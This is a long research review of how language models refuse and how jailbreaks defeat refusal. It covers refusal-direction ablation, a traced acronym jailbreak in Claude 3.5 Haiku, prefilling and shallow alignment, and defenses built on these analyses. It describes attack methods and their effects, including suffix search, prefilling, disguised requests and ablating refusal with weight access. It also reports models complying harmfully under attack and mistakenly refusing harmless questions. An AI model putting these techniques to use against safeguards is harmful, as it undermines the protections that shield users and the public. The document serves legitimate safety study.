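# Mechanistic analyses of jailbreaks and the defenses they have produced

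## How models refuse, and what it means for a defense to come from an analysis

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Most researchers who study jailbreaks try prompts, count the harmful answers, and sometimes train the model against the prompts that succeeded. A smaller group, working in mechanistic interpretability, studies which internal computations produce a refusal and how a jailbreak interferes with them. Over the same years, other researchers proposed defenses that also act on a model's internals, including representation rerouting, latent adversarial training and refusal-feature adversarial training. Whether these defenses grew out of the interpretability studies is partly a historical question, and answering it requires some knowledge of how a model arrives at a refusal.

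### From tokens to answers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write an answer, it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, stresses in its developer guide *Chat templates* that this holds for every language model, whether or not it was trained for chat.

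Inside the model, which is almost always of the type known as a transformer, each token becomes a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer performs two operations on it. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at one token gives a weight to that token and each earlier one, and brings in a mixture of what their vectors contain. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each position on its own. Both operations add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. For the vector xᵢ of the token at position i, one layer therefore computes

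x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

This running vector, to which every layer adds, is called the residual stream, an idea that the Bau Lab's course material on transformers credits to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the intermediate numbers in this process activations. Activations change with every prompt, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training.

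The additive structure makes much of the later analysis possible. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can measure how much a particular head contributed along any direction in it. Many interpretability researchers also think that models represent concepts as directions. The sentiment of a sentence, for example, would correspond to how far the vector extends along one direction. A direction or learned unit that stands for a recognisable concept is called a feature.

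Chat assistant software wraps the user's message in a chat template, a set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn starts and stops and where the assistant's begins. Hugging Face warns that a chat model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers. A few template tokens always sit between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. Researchers often look for refusal at these positions because the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything.

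Models learn to refuse during training. Developers first train a base model to continue text from a huge corpus. They then fine-tune it, either on example conversations or by preference optimization, which shifts the model toward responses that raters or another model prefer. This second stage includes refusal training, which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes as enabling a model to decline inappropriate or unsupported requests instead of complying indiscriminately. Because training produces refusals by adjusting billions of weights, without anyone writing an explicit rule, researchers have to run experiments to find out what computation produces them.

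### The main attacks and how researchers grade them

Four families of attack recur in the studies. In suffix search, an algorithm looks for a string that prevents refusal when the attacker appends it to the request. The standard algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to choose token swaps that make a compliant opening more likely. *Snare* (2026) credits GCG with pioneering the approach. In rewriting attacks such as PAIR and TAP, a second language model drafts the prompt and revises it based on the target's replies. Role-play templates place the request inside a story or assign the model a character. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, and the model continues from there.

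The usual measure of all of them is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate depends heavily on the judge, the person or program that decides what counts as success. Early studies used string matching. Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that this method counted a response as a successful jailbreak if it did not open with a stock refusal phrase. Researchers have since moved to trained classifiers, language models that act as judges, and rubrics that score how specific and convincing an answer is.

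The grading method can decide the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models and graded the responses in three ways. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when graded by string matching, but 2.7% of the time when graded by a model with a rubric. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal phrase but gave no help. The number of attempts also matters. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries.

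Studies disagree on how accurate the newer judges are. Mu compared six of them with human labels and found that the best agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 responses, while the widely used StrongREJECT and HarmBench judges reached 89.5% and 88.3%. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked four judges, including HarmBench's, against 6,642 human labels and found them on average only slightly better than chance. Some of the gap comes from sampling. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that an automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals that fill an ordinary test. But Mu's second dataset also left out refusals, and the best judge still agreed with people on 95.2% of it, so sampling probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Success rates from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. A before-and-after comparison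 within one paper is safer, but a defense may still change the style of a model's answers enough to cause the judge to mislabel them.

### The refusal direction

The best-known account of how chat models refuse comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Their method begins with two sets of ordinary instructions, 128 harmful and 128 harmless. They ran each instruction through a model and recorded the residual stream at a given layer and at a given template token after the instruction. Then they averaged each set and subtracted:

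μ = mean of x over the harmful instructions

ν = mean of x over the harmless instructions

r = μ − ν

The difference-in-means is calculated by averaging the model's state over requests it refuses and over requests it answers, then subtracting one average from the other. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of requests have in common, such as being English sentences or being instructions, and leaves the direction along which the model's state differs, on average, between them.

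Every combination of layer and token position yields a candidate for r, and Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 further instructions of each kind. They kept only candidates that induced refusal when added and could be removed with almost no change in the model's behavior on harmless prompts. From these, they picked the one for each model whose removal suppressed refusal most. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction found there might simply encode the word "I", with which many refusals begin. Blocking that direction would stop the model from saying the word but wouldn't help explain refusal.

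To remove the direction they used directional ablation. Let r̂ be r scaled to length one. The product r̂ᵀx is a single number that measures how far x extends along r̂, and multiplying it by r̂ gives the part of x that lies along that direction. Subtracting this part gives

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The result has no component left along r̂, since r̂ᵀx′ = r̂ᵀx − (r̂ᵀr̂)(r̂ᵀx) = 0.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose harmful instructions have the mean activation (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). Then r = (3, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0), because the means differ only in the first coordinate. If a new harmful request has the activation (3.8, 2), its component along r̂ is 3.8, and ablation turns the activation into (0, 2). The second coordinate, which might carry the topic of the request, is unchanged, but the first is now below the harmless average of 1. Ablation removes the whole component from harmless prompts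 too, which is why the check on harmless behavior was necessary. The opposite intervention, adding r, would move a harmless activation of (1.2, 2) to (4.2, 2), where the first coordinate is above the harmful average of 4.

Arditi and colleagues tried both interventions on 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse through preference optimization and others through fine-tuning on examples. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction at every layer and token made them refuse less often and give harmful answers, as measured by a list of stock refusal phrases and by Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B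 refused to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

The effect was fairly specific. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before the direction was removed and 79.8 after. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all the models, by 2.3 points in Llama 3 70B. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because its questions about misinformation and stereotypes are similar to requests that models refuse. The finding also gave anyone with a model's weights a simple way to disable its refusals.

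These experiments show that r causally affects refusal, but they leave open whether refusal also depends on something else. The original results suggested that it might. With r removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a standard set of requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but to only 22.6% with its default one. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and warned that r might just as easily represent something like "harm" or "danger" as refusal.

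Later studies support this caution. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. It found cones, which are regions in which every direction controls refusal, and several directions that work independently of one another. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including responses to requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Many of these directions were quite different, yet adding any one of them raised refusal in much the same way. With the safety direction ablated, the model still refused 30 to 50% of the requests that were not about safety.

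A different objection concerns what the refusal direction represents. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the instruction's last token cluster by whether the prompt is harmful, while activations at the end of the template cluster by whether the model will refuse. They extracted a harmfulness direction from the activations at the instruction's last token, then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, whereas pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

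Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, complicate matters further. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered one such model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, away from refusal on 100 harmful requests. It complied with 39% of them when its original reasoning was kept, and with 94% when it could write new reasoning under the same steering. This is a single small model, but its written reasoning evidently carried part of the refusal. Researchers still use the 2024 method as a starting point. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, applies the same subtraction of means to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The direction has held up well as a way to control refusal in ordinary chat models, but it is much less secure as a complete description of refusal.

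### Three routes to a defense

A defense can come from an analysis when researchers work out what a jailbreak does inside the model and someone, often the same researchers, then designs training or monitoring to block that step. *HARC* (2026) is a clear example. It starts from the finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separable directions, and that jailbreaks suppress these directions before the answer begins. It then fine-tunes the model to couple the two. Refusal-feature adversarial training also uses the refusal direction in its procedure, teaching a model to refuse even when that direction is ablated.

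Other defenses act on activations without any such explanation. In latent adversarial training, an algorithm searches for a disturbance of the model's activations that brings out harmful behavior, and the model then learns to behave well despite it. The designer needs access to the residual stream but not a theory of how a real prompt would produce that disturbance. A probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as harmfulness from the activations, can also work well even if nobody knows why the prompts it catches would have succeeded. Representation rerouting operates on activations too, but that alone doesn't show whether the idea came from an analysis.

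The remaining route is black-box adversarial training, in which developers attack the model, collect the prompts that succeed, and train the model to refuse them. Despite the name, the attack may need full access to the weights. GCG, for example, finds its suffixes by computing gradients back through every layer. These gradients indicate which token swaps would make a compliant opening more likely, but they don't identify the heads that respond to the suffix or the feature that fails to appear as a result. A developer can therefore train a model on GCG suffixes without explaining how they affect its internals.

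So the use of internals is a poor test of whether a defense came from an analysis. A better test is whether its designers could have built it if nobody had explained a jailbreak. They plainly could not have if the training objective contains a quantity that an analysis discovered, such as r̂. They probably could have if the paper only cites an analysis in its introduction, or offers one afterwards to explain a method that already worked. A defense that came from an analysis can still be weak. If refusal depends on several independent directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, then training a model to withstand the loss of one may leave it exposed to the loss of another.

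The refusal direction does not clearly meet this test. Arditi and colleagues computed it from harmful and harmless instructions that included no jailbreaks, so on its own it explains refusal but not attacks. It becomes relevant to jailbreaks only when someone shows that an attack works by suppressing it, which the same paper did for one adversarial suffix on one small model.

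## Tracing a single jailbreak through Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a single jailbreak through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Such tracing is one way to learn what a jailbreak changes in a model. The jailbreak hides the word "bomb" in the initials of a nonsense phrase. The user asks the model to put the letters together, explain how to make one, and answer immediately, without step-by-step reasoning. Haiku writes the word, names some ingredients in one sentence, and then says that it cannot provide detailed instructions. When the user asks directly how to make a bomb, Haiku refuses from the first word.

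The attack is a good subject because it only partly works. The model complies and then refuses a few words later in the same answer, so the researchers could look for what was missing at the start and present by the end.

### Attribution graphs

The method comes from a companion paper by the same team, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. A single neuron in an MLP usually responds to several unrelated things, so a map of neurons is hard for a person to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units are the features, and most of them are inactive on any given token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, then

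aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here aₗ lists the activations of the features at layer l, and ŷₗ is the transcoder's estimate of the real MLP's output at that layer. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimate and the real output, plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

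The estimate is never perfect. To study one prompt, the researchers add the leftover differences back in as "error nodes", and they copy the attention patterns from the real model's run and hold them fixed. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (total weight of the direct paths from s to t)

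The total input to feature t is the sum of all such effects. If three earlier features contribute 2, 1.5 and −0.5, the input is 3, and a researcher can see how much each one mattered. An attribution graph maps these effects from the tokens of the prompt, through the features, to the next token of the answer. A raw graph can have millions of edges. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes remain. Researchers then group related features by hand and label them by reading passages of text that activate them.

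A graph of the substitute model is only a hypothesis about Haiku, because two models can reach the same output by different routes. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by strengthening or suppressing the features in Haiku itself and observing what it wrote. They fixed their labels and groupings before measuring these effects, which limited their room to fit the explanation to the results. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases all come from that group.

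### Refusing the direct question

Haiku's refusals very often begin with "I", so the researchers traced the graph back from that token. When the user asks outright how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates a cluster of features for bombs and weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features specific to making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. The dangerous-weapons features, together with features that respond to the chat format, activate a cluster for harmful requests and refusals, which promotes "I".

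The combination matters because the topic alone is often harmless. Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but it declines to write one for cleaning with both, which produces toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues also found a similar two-stage arrangement in connections that hold across prompts. Features for particular harms, such as backdoors in hacking, are active mostly in ordinary text like that used in pretraining. They feed into general "harmful request" features, which are active mostly when a user asks a chat assistant for something harmful. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. This suggests that a model learns about many separate harms during pretraining and that fine-tuning later connects them to shared features for harmful requests.

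Across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced refusals, and they clustered weakly by meaning. The researchers take this as support for the view that refusal has more than one direction. They add that the direction found in earlier studies may represent harm in general more than refusal.

### The word comes before the concept

Haiku begins its response to the jailbreak with the hidden word, but the graph suggests that it does so without first decoding the request and choosing to answer. For each word in the phrase, features for that word combine with features for taking initials to promote a letter in a particular position. These operations run in parallel, and each adds separately to the probability of the output. They don't converge on a feature for the assembled word before the output. Ameisen and colleagues traced a harmless acronym in the same way and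 found similar letter-by-letter paths, but those paths also fed a feature for the finished acronym.

Haiku's mistakes fit this account. It nearly always gets the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time ends the word wrongly, for example with an extra letter. A model that retrieved the concept before spelling it would be unlikely to make this error. The features for one of the letters do not contribute positively to the output at all, and this part of the graph remains puzzling.

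Before Haiku writes the word "bomb", nothing triggers a refusal because no feature for the dangerous topic is active. The model processes its own output as it does any other text, so features for bombs become active once it has written the word. Yet it continues its answer, and the graphs for the next few words show mostly copying and routine grammar, with no strong path toward a refusal.

An attribution graph contains only active features, so it can't explain why others were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues had to search by hand for harm-related features on that token. They found two plausible candidates, which reached about 30% and 10% of their highest activation on the direct question. Two other features, on the tokens just before the answer begins, reached only about 2%.

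The researchers think Haiku had both halves of the request but had not joined them. The instruction to explain how to make something is in the user's turn, while the word "bomb" appears only in the model's answer. Attention heads would have had to combine the two at one position, and apparently they failed to. Haiku then restated the request at the start of its answer, which put "make" and "bomb" side by side. At this second mention of "bomb", both of the "making a bomb" features rose to roughly 80% of their level on the direct question.

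The researchers tested this by activating one of the features for making a bomb when the word first appears, at ten times the strength it would later reach naturally. Features for harmful requests became active, and Haiku could be made to refuse immediately. They then tried features that respond to bombs in general, at a range of strengths. Refusal never became the most likely outcome, and its probability rose from almost nothing to at most 6%.

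This comparison is the best evidence in the case study. Both interventions add dangerous content at the same token, but only the specific feature reliably leads to refusal, as the hypothesis predicts. The tenfold strength calls for some caution because it takes the model well outside its normal range. The result shows that the feature can trigger a refusal at that position, but it is weaker evidence that the feature's absence was the only thing preventing one.

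### Waiting for the end of the sentence

By the time Haiku has restated the request, it represents the request as harmful almost as strongly as it does when asked directly, but it still goes on to name ingredients. Zhao and colleagues had found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and here Haiku represents the harm without refusing within the same sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues tracked the chance of refusal word by word. Immediately after the restatement, the model had about a 5% chance of writing "I" and going on to refuse. One word later, after the verb that opens the instructions, about 30% of continuations avoided the answer, for instance by mentioning unnamed chemicals that the model would not discuss further. The first figure is the probability of one token and the second is a share of whole continuations, so they don't show that refusal was becoming more likely.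 The researchers checked each plausible alternative token at each position after the first ingredient and found that Haiku would very probably keep listing ingredients until it reached a full stop or a comma that ended the clause.

Once the sentence ended, the model refused, beginning with "However". In the graph for that word, features for harmful requests combine with "new sentence" features, which are active on full stops. The harmful-request features receive input from bomb-making features, which are active on the model's own restatement. A second group of refusal features suppresses "However" and promotes "I", so the graph contains two competing ways of refusing.

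To find out what the "new sentence" features do, the researchers set them to zero in two ways. When they held the attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly dropped "However" and refused directly. When they let the attention patterns respond to the change, it kept complying. The features therefore seem to affect refusal mainly by changing the attention patterns, a step the graph leaves out. From this finding, the researchers also predicted that if sentence boundaries give the model a chance to refuse, removing them should delay the refusal. When they asked for an answer without punctuation, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective.

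Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes this as a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms. Once the model begins a sentence, many features push it to finish the sentence coherently, even after it has detected that it should refuse. The paper itself more tentatively describes the word-by-word probabilities as broadly consistent with this idea. The punctuation test also supports it, but asking for unpunctuated text changes the prompt in other ways, by adding an instruction and making the style less usual. The effect is also fragile. Replacing one word of the phrase with another that has the same initial made Haiku refuse with high probability as soon as it had restated the request.

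Lindsey and colleagues compare this stage of the answer to prefilling. In the acronym jailbreak, the model writes the opening itself but then has much the same problem stopping partway through.

### The same pull in a mistaken refusal

A month later, in the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, team members Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a related prompt that they had left out of the paper. It gave Haiku the letters of the word separately, without the disguising phrase, and Haiku refused. They had chosen this prompt as a halfway point between the direct question and the successful jailbreak, and had expected it to weaken refusal slightly.

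At first, the graph resembled the one in the original study. Haiku assembled the letters, and features for bombs became active. These led to features for harmful requests and then to the "I" that begins the refusal. But Chen and Lindsey found no features specific to making a bomb. The word "make" only weakly supported one early harm feature, and otherwise the path ran directly from the topic to the refusal. In the original study, a general bomb feature could barely produce a refusal.

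They reasoned that if "make" had so little influence, changing it should hardly matter. They asked instead how to *detect* a bomb, still giving the letters separately, and Haiku refused again. Its first sentence was almost the same as before and wrongly implied that the user wanted to create explosives. It refused even when the user asked the harmless question plainly and spelled out only the word "bomb". Yet it answered the question about detection when the word was written normally or hidden in the initials of the phrase. Tests without access to the model's internals confirmed that spelling out the letters, supposedly a halfway point between the direct question and the jailbreak, made Haiku more likely to refuse than the direct question did.

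Chen and Lindsey then traced the word "creating" in the mistaken refusal to the concept of a bomb and a tendency to name something the model would refuse to do. They interpret this to mean that starting a refusal commits the model to finishing it, just as starting an answer had. Once Haiku had begun to say what it does not provide, it had to name a forbidden activity to complete the sentence, and making bombs was a likely candidate whatever the user had asked.

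Two interventions were consistent with this. Strongly suppressing the features for saying "bomb" reduced the features for saying "making" to 1% of their original activation, and Haiku completed the refusal with a different forbidden activity, identifying specific people. Suppressing the refusal features led it to write "bomb detection", which described the question correctly but is not something it normally refuses to discuss. These interventions test the coherence account more directly than anything in the original case, because each changes only one of the two sources, and the end of the sentence changes as the account predicts for that source.

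The follow-up leaves the first decision to refuse unexplained. The bomb feature that seemed to promote refusal was more active on a plain question about detecting bombs, which Haiku answers, so it can't be the cause by itself. Chen and Lindsey found mainly error nodes behind the remaining harm features. They speculate that Haiku learned to refuse spelled-out words because they appeared in jailbreaks used to train it, but they found no feature for obscured text that would support this.

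The same note warns that some features had appeared to be specifically about making bombs because the passages used to display them came from too narrow a dataset. On more varied text, one of them was just as active on a username and on an emoji. The original explanation depends on the difference between features for bombs and features for making bombs, so such mislabelling could seriously weaken it. The intervention results still give the explanation some support, because they show that the features have different effects whatever their labels.

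### Blind spots in the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs. Tracing a prompt can show that a mechanism exists, but they say other jailbreaks probably work in other ways. In the follow-up, one model refused two requests about the same object through different mechanisms, so the details of one trace may tell us little about other prompts. The method also has three gaps that all affect the jailbreak case.

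The most serious limitation is that the graphs take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why a head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered B because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model connected the right year to the question. The central claim about the jailbreak is that heads failed to join a verb in the prompt to a noun in the answer. The graph omits this part of the computation, so the researchers inferred the failure from feature activations and interventions. The feature for making a bomb produced a refusal only when they let attention patterns change in response.

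Later work on Haiku has begun to fill this gap. In the November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, although in about 93% of cases the model's "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option. They found that harm-detection features interacted with a refusal feature inside the attention heads that normally select the answer, and drew attention away from the correct one. Suppressing that single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. The study examined withholding and did not use jailbreak prompts, but it shows that harm and refusal features in this model can act on each other through attention. This makes the explanation of the jailbreak more plausible,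 though the study did not test it.

The second gap is that the graph omits inactive features, even though a jailbreak often succeeds because a feature did not activate. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts to find features that are active in one and inactive in the other. For Haiku, the direct question served as the comparison prompt. Without a well-chosen baseline, a researcher would have to look through millions of inactive features.

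The third gap is error nodes. It is likely to be worst for jailbreaks, because transcoders learn from typical text and many jailbreaks use very unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues describe a scrambled request for malicious software, which the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, so they couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The acronym jailbreak may have been possible to trace partly because it used ordinary English words.

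Circuit tracing is also hard to scale. Anthropic estimated in March 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. An alternative is to compare many graphs statistically without explaining each one in detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared 30 pairs of clean and attacked prompts on a Llama model, measuring how far each attack rerouted the paths through the graph. In the first six layers, rerouting predicted whether the jailbreak succeeded, with a correlation of 0.461, or about a fifth of the variation in success. The relationship weakened across 16 layers, which the paper attributes to poorer transcoders at several of the added layers. The estimate is rough because it uses only 30 pairs, and a correlation can't identify which step failed in a particular attack, as the Haiku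 study does.

### No defense credited to the study

Neither the case study nor its follow-up trained a model to resist the jailbreak or tested any other defense. Lindsey and colleagues ended by asking whether models generally have trouble combining information from the prompt with information from their own answer, and whether punctuation generally helps a model correct itself. Work on defenses might take up both questions. They were more interested in auditing models for hidden reasoning, but cautioned that a search with their current tools could easily miss a problem there too.

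The later defense most likely to have drawn on this analysis is Anthropic's own system for blocking jailbreaks, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes. Two of its parts look like remedies for what happened in Haiku. One is a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, so it could connect a request in the prompt with a dangerous word in the answer. The other is a probe that reads the model's activations throughout the answer. A monitor that checked activations only before the answer began would probably have missed the acronym jailbreak, but one that kept checking would have had a much stronger signal after the model restated the request.

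Cunningham and colleagues introduced the combined classifier after adversarial testing revealed attacks that split a harmful request into fragments or disguised the answer. They added the probes to reduce computing costs, and credit them to work on linear classifiers going back to 2016. Their paper cites neither the Haiku study nor *Circuit Tracing*. Anthropic's announcement of the system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says the probes build on the company's interpretability research but names no particular study.

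The Haiku study may have influenced the defense informally, since Hoagy Cunningham and Andrew Persic helped develop the probes and also co-wrote the study. But the documented reasons for the design do not depend on the tracing of the acronym jailbreak. If a defense counts as coming from an explanation only when its designers needed that explanation, this one did not come from the trace.

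## Why a model keeps going once it has started to comply

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused once it reached the end of a sentence, but many models never stop once they have begun a harmful answer. Researchers measured this behavior in models' outputs before anyone traced it inside a model. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt attributed it to competing objectives. A chat model is trained to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of 32 harmful prompts when they asked it to begin with an enthusiastic phrase and 6% when they asked for a plain greeting instead, a difference of about five prompts. They reasoned that a refusal almost never follows an enthusiastic opening in ordinary text, so pretraining pushes the model to continue. They had no access to GPT-4's weights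 to check this explanation.

### Alignment in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, used open models, so they could compare an aligned chat model with its base model. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then gave both models the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to token k. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

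Dₖ = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the aligned model's probability for the token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there were only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the aligned model gives them 99% and 1%, and the base model 10% and 90%, then D₁ is 0.99 × ln 9.9 + 0.01 × ln 0.011, or about 2.2. At a later position where the two models agree exactly, D is zero.

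For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence between the aligned and base models was far higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that training has changed how the answer begins and left the rest much as it was. Such training can still look successful because the probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training drives the first factor to zero, the product is zero however high the second factor is. An attacker who supplies the first token removes the only factor that training changed.

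A prefilling attack starts the model's response with the first few tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. Without an attack, the chat version of Llama 2 7B almost never gave a harmful answer. With 5 tokens prefilled, it gave one 42.1% of the time. The rate rose to 51.5% at 10 tokens, 56.1% at 20 and 57.0% at 40, so most of the increase came from the first 5 tokens.

A model that has started to refuse also tends to continue, as Haiku did when it began a refusal by mistake. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answer began with a short apology and the start of a refusal. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither base model had been through safety training, so models appear to learn to finish refusals from ordinary text.

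Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers do not write a harmful paragraph and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely generates a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

Their fine-tuning experiments support this account. When they trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, six gradient steps raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its output probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. They then repeated the attack with a penalty on changes to these probabilities, mainly at the first five tokens. Full fine-tuning on the harmful examples produced a success rate of 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it.

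### Training on answers that recover

If models keep complying because they were never trained to recover after starting a harmful answer, one remedy is to train them to do so. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model was trained to refuse immediately. The other half, it was given the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained to refuse from there, even mid-sentence. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions, with its own earlier answers as targets.

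The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended, and the success rate of prefilling fell to 2.8% with 5 prefilled tokens and 4.5% with 40. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. This defense came from an explanation of why jailbreaks succeed, but the explanation concerns output probabilities, so designing the defense didn't require identifying a feature, a head or a direction.

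In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) later found that the protection weakens as the prefilled harmful text gets longer. After 500 tokens, recovery-trained models refused only about 40% of the time, while models without that training almost never refused. The training had therefore generalised somewhat beyond the 100 tokens in the original recipe, but not to every length. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens. The protection was also easy to lose by accident. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut one recovery-trained model's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

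Changing the order of training examples may also deepen alignment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged curriculum with standard preference optimization by measuring how strongly each suppresses unsafe answers at each token. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, which the paper calls a mechanistic explanation for the model's better resistance to prefilling. The result is useful evidence about depth, but like Qi and colleagues' measure, it describes the model's outputs and not the computation that produces them.

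An explicit decision to refuse may not hold either. *ShallowDefend* (2026) forced models to commit to refusing, then prefilled the start of a harmful reply. In models without the paper's safety training, a few prefilled tokens erased most of the protection. The training made the protection last considerably longer in Llama but only slightly longer in Qwen3, and it eventually decayed in both.

### Grammar, consistency and format

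A model might keep going because it is completing a grammatical sentence, staying consistent with the answer it has begun, or keeping to a format the user requested. The experiments so far do not distinguish these pressures, and there may be others.

The grammatical explanation makes the most specific prediction, that refusal should become easier at the end of a sentence, and this happened in Haiku. But a harmful answer of 500 tokens contains many sentence endings, and untrained models pass all of them without refusing. Grammatical coherence can therefore explain a delay of a clause or a sentence, but not why a model continues for pages.

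The natural explanation is that the model stays consistent with the existing answer, but behavior alone cannot show how this works. A prefilled model might no longer represent the request as harmful. It might still represent the harm while some mechanism suppresses refusal, or it might simply predict the most likely next words after a compliant opening. All three would produce the same success rates and much the same divergence curves.

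Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tried to separate these possibilities by examining the internal activations of four small models from three families. A short affirmative prefill cut refusals by Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%. The prompts that now succeeded still had an average harm score of 0.975 on a probe at the last token of the prompt, compared with 0.055 for harmless prompts. The prefill cannot change these scores, because later tokens do not affect earlier ones in a transformer. The model had therefore represented the requests as clearly harmful before the prefill, so a failure to recognise harm does not explain its compliance.

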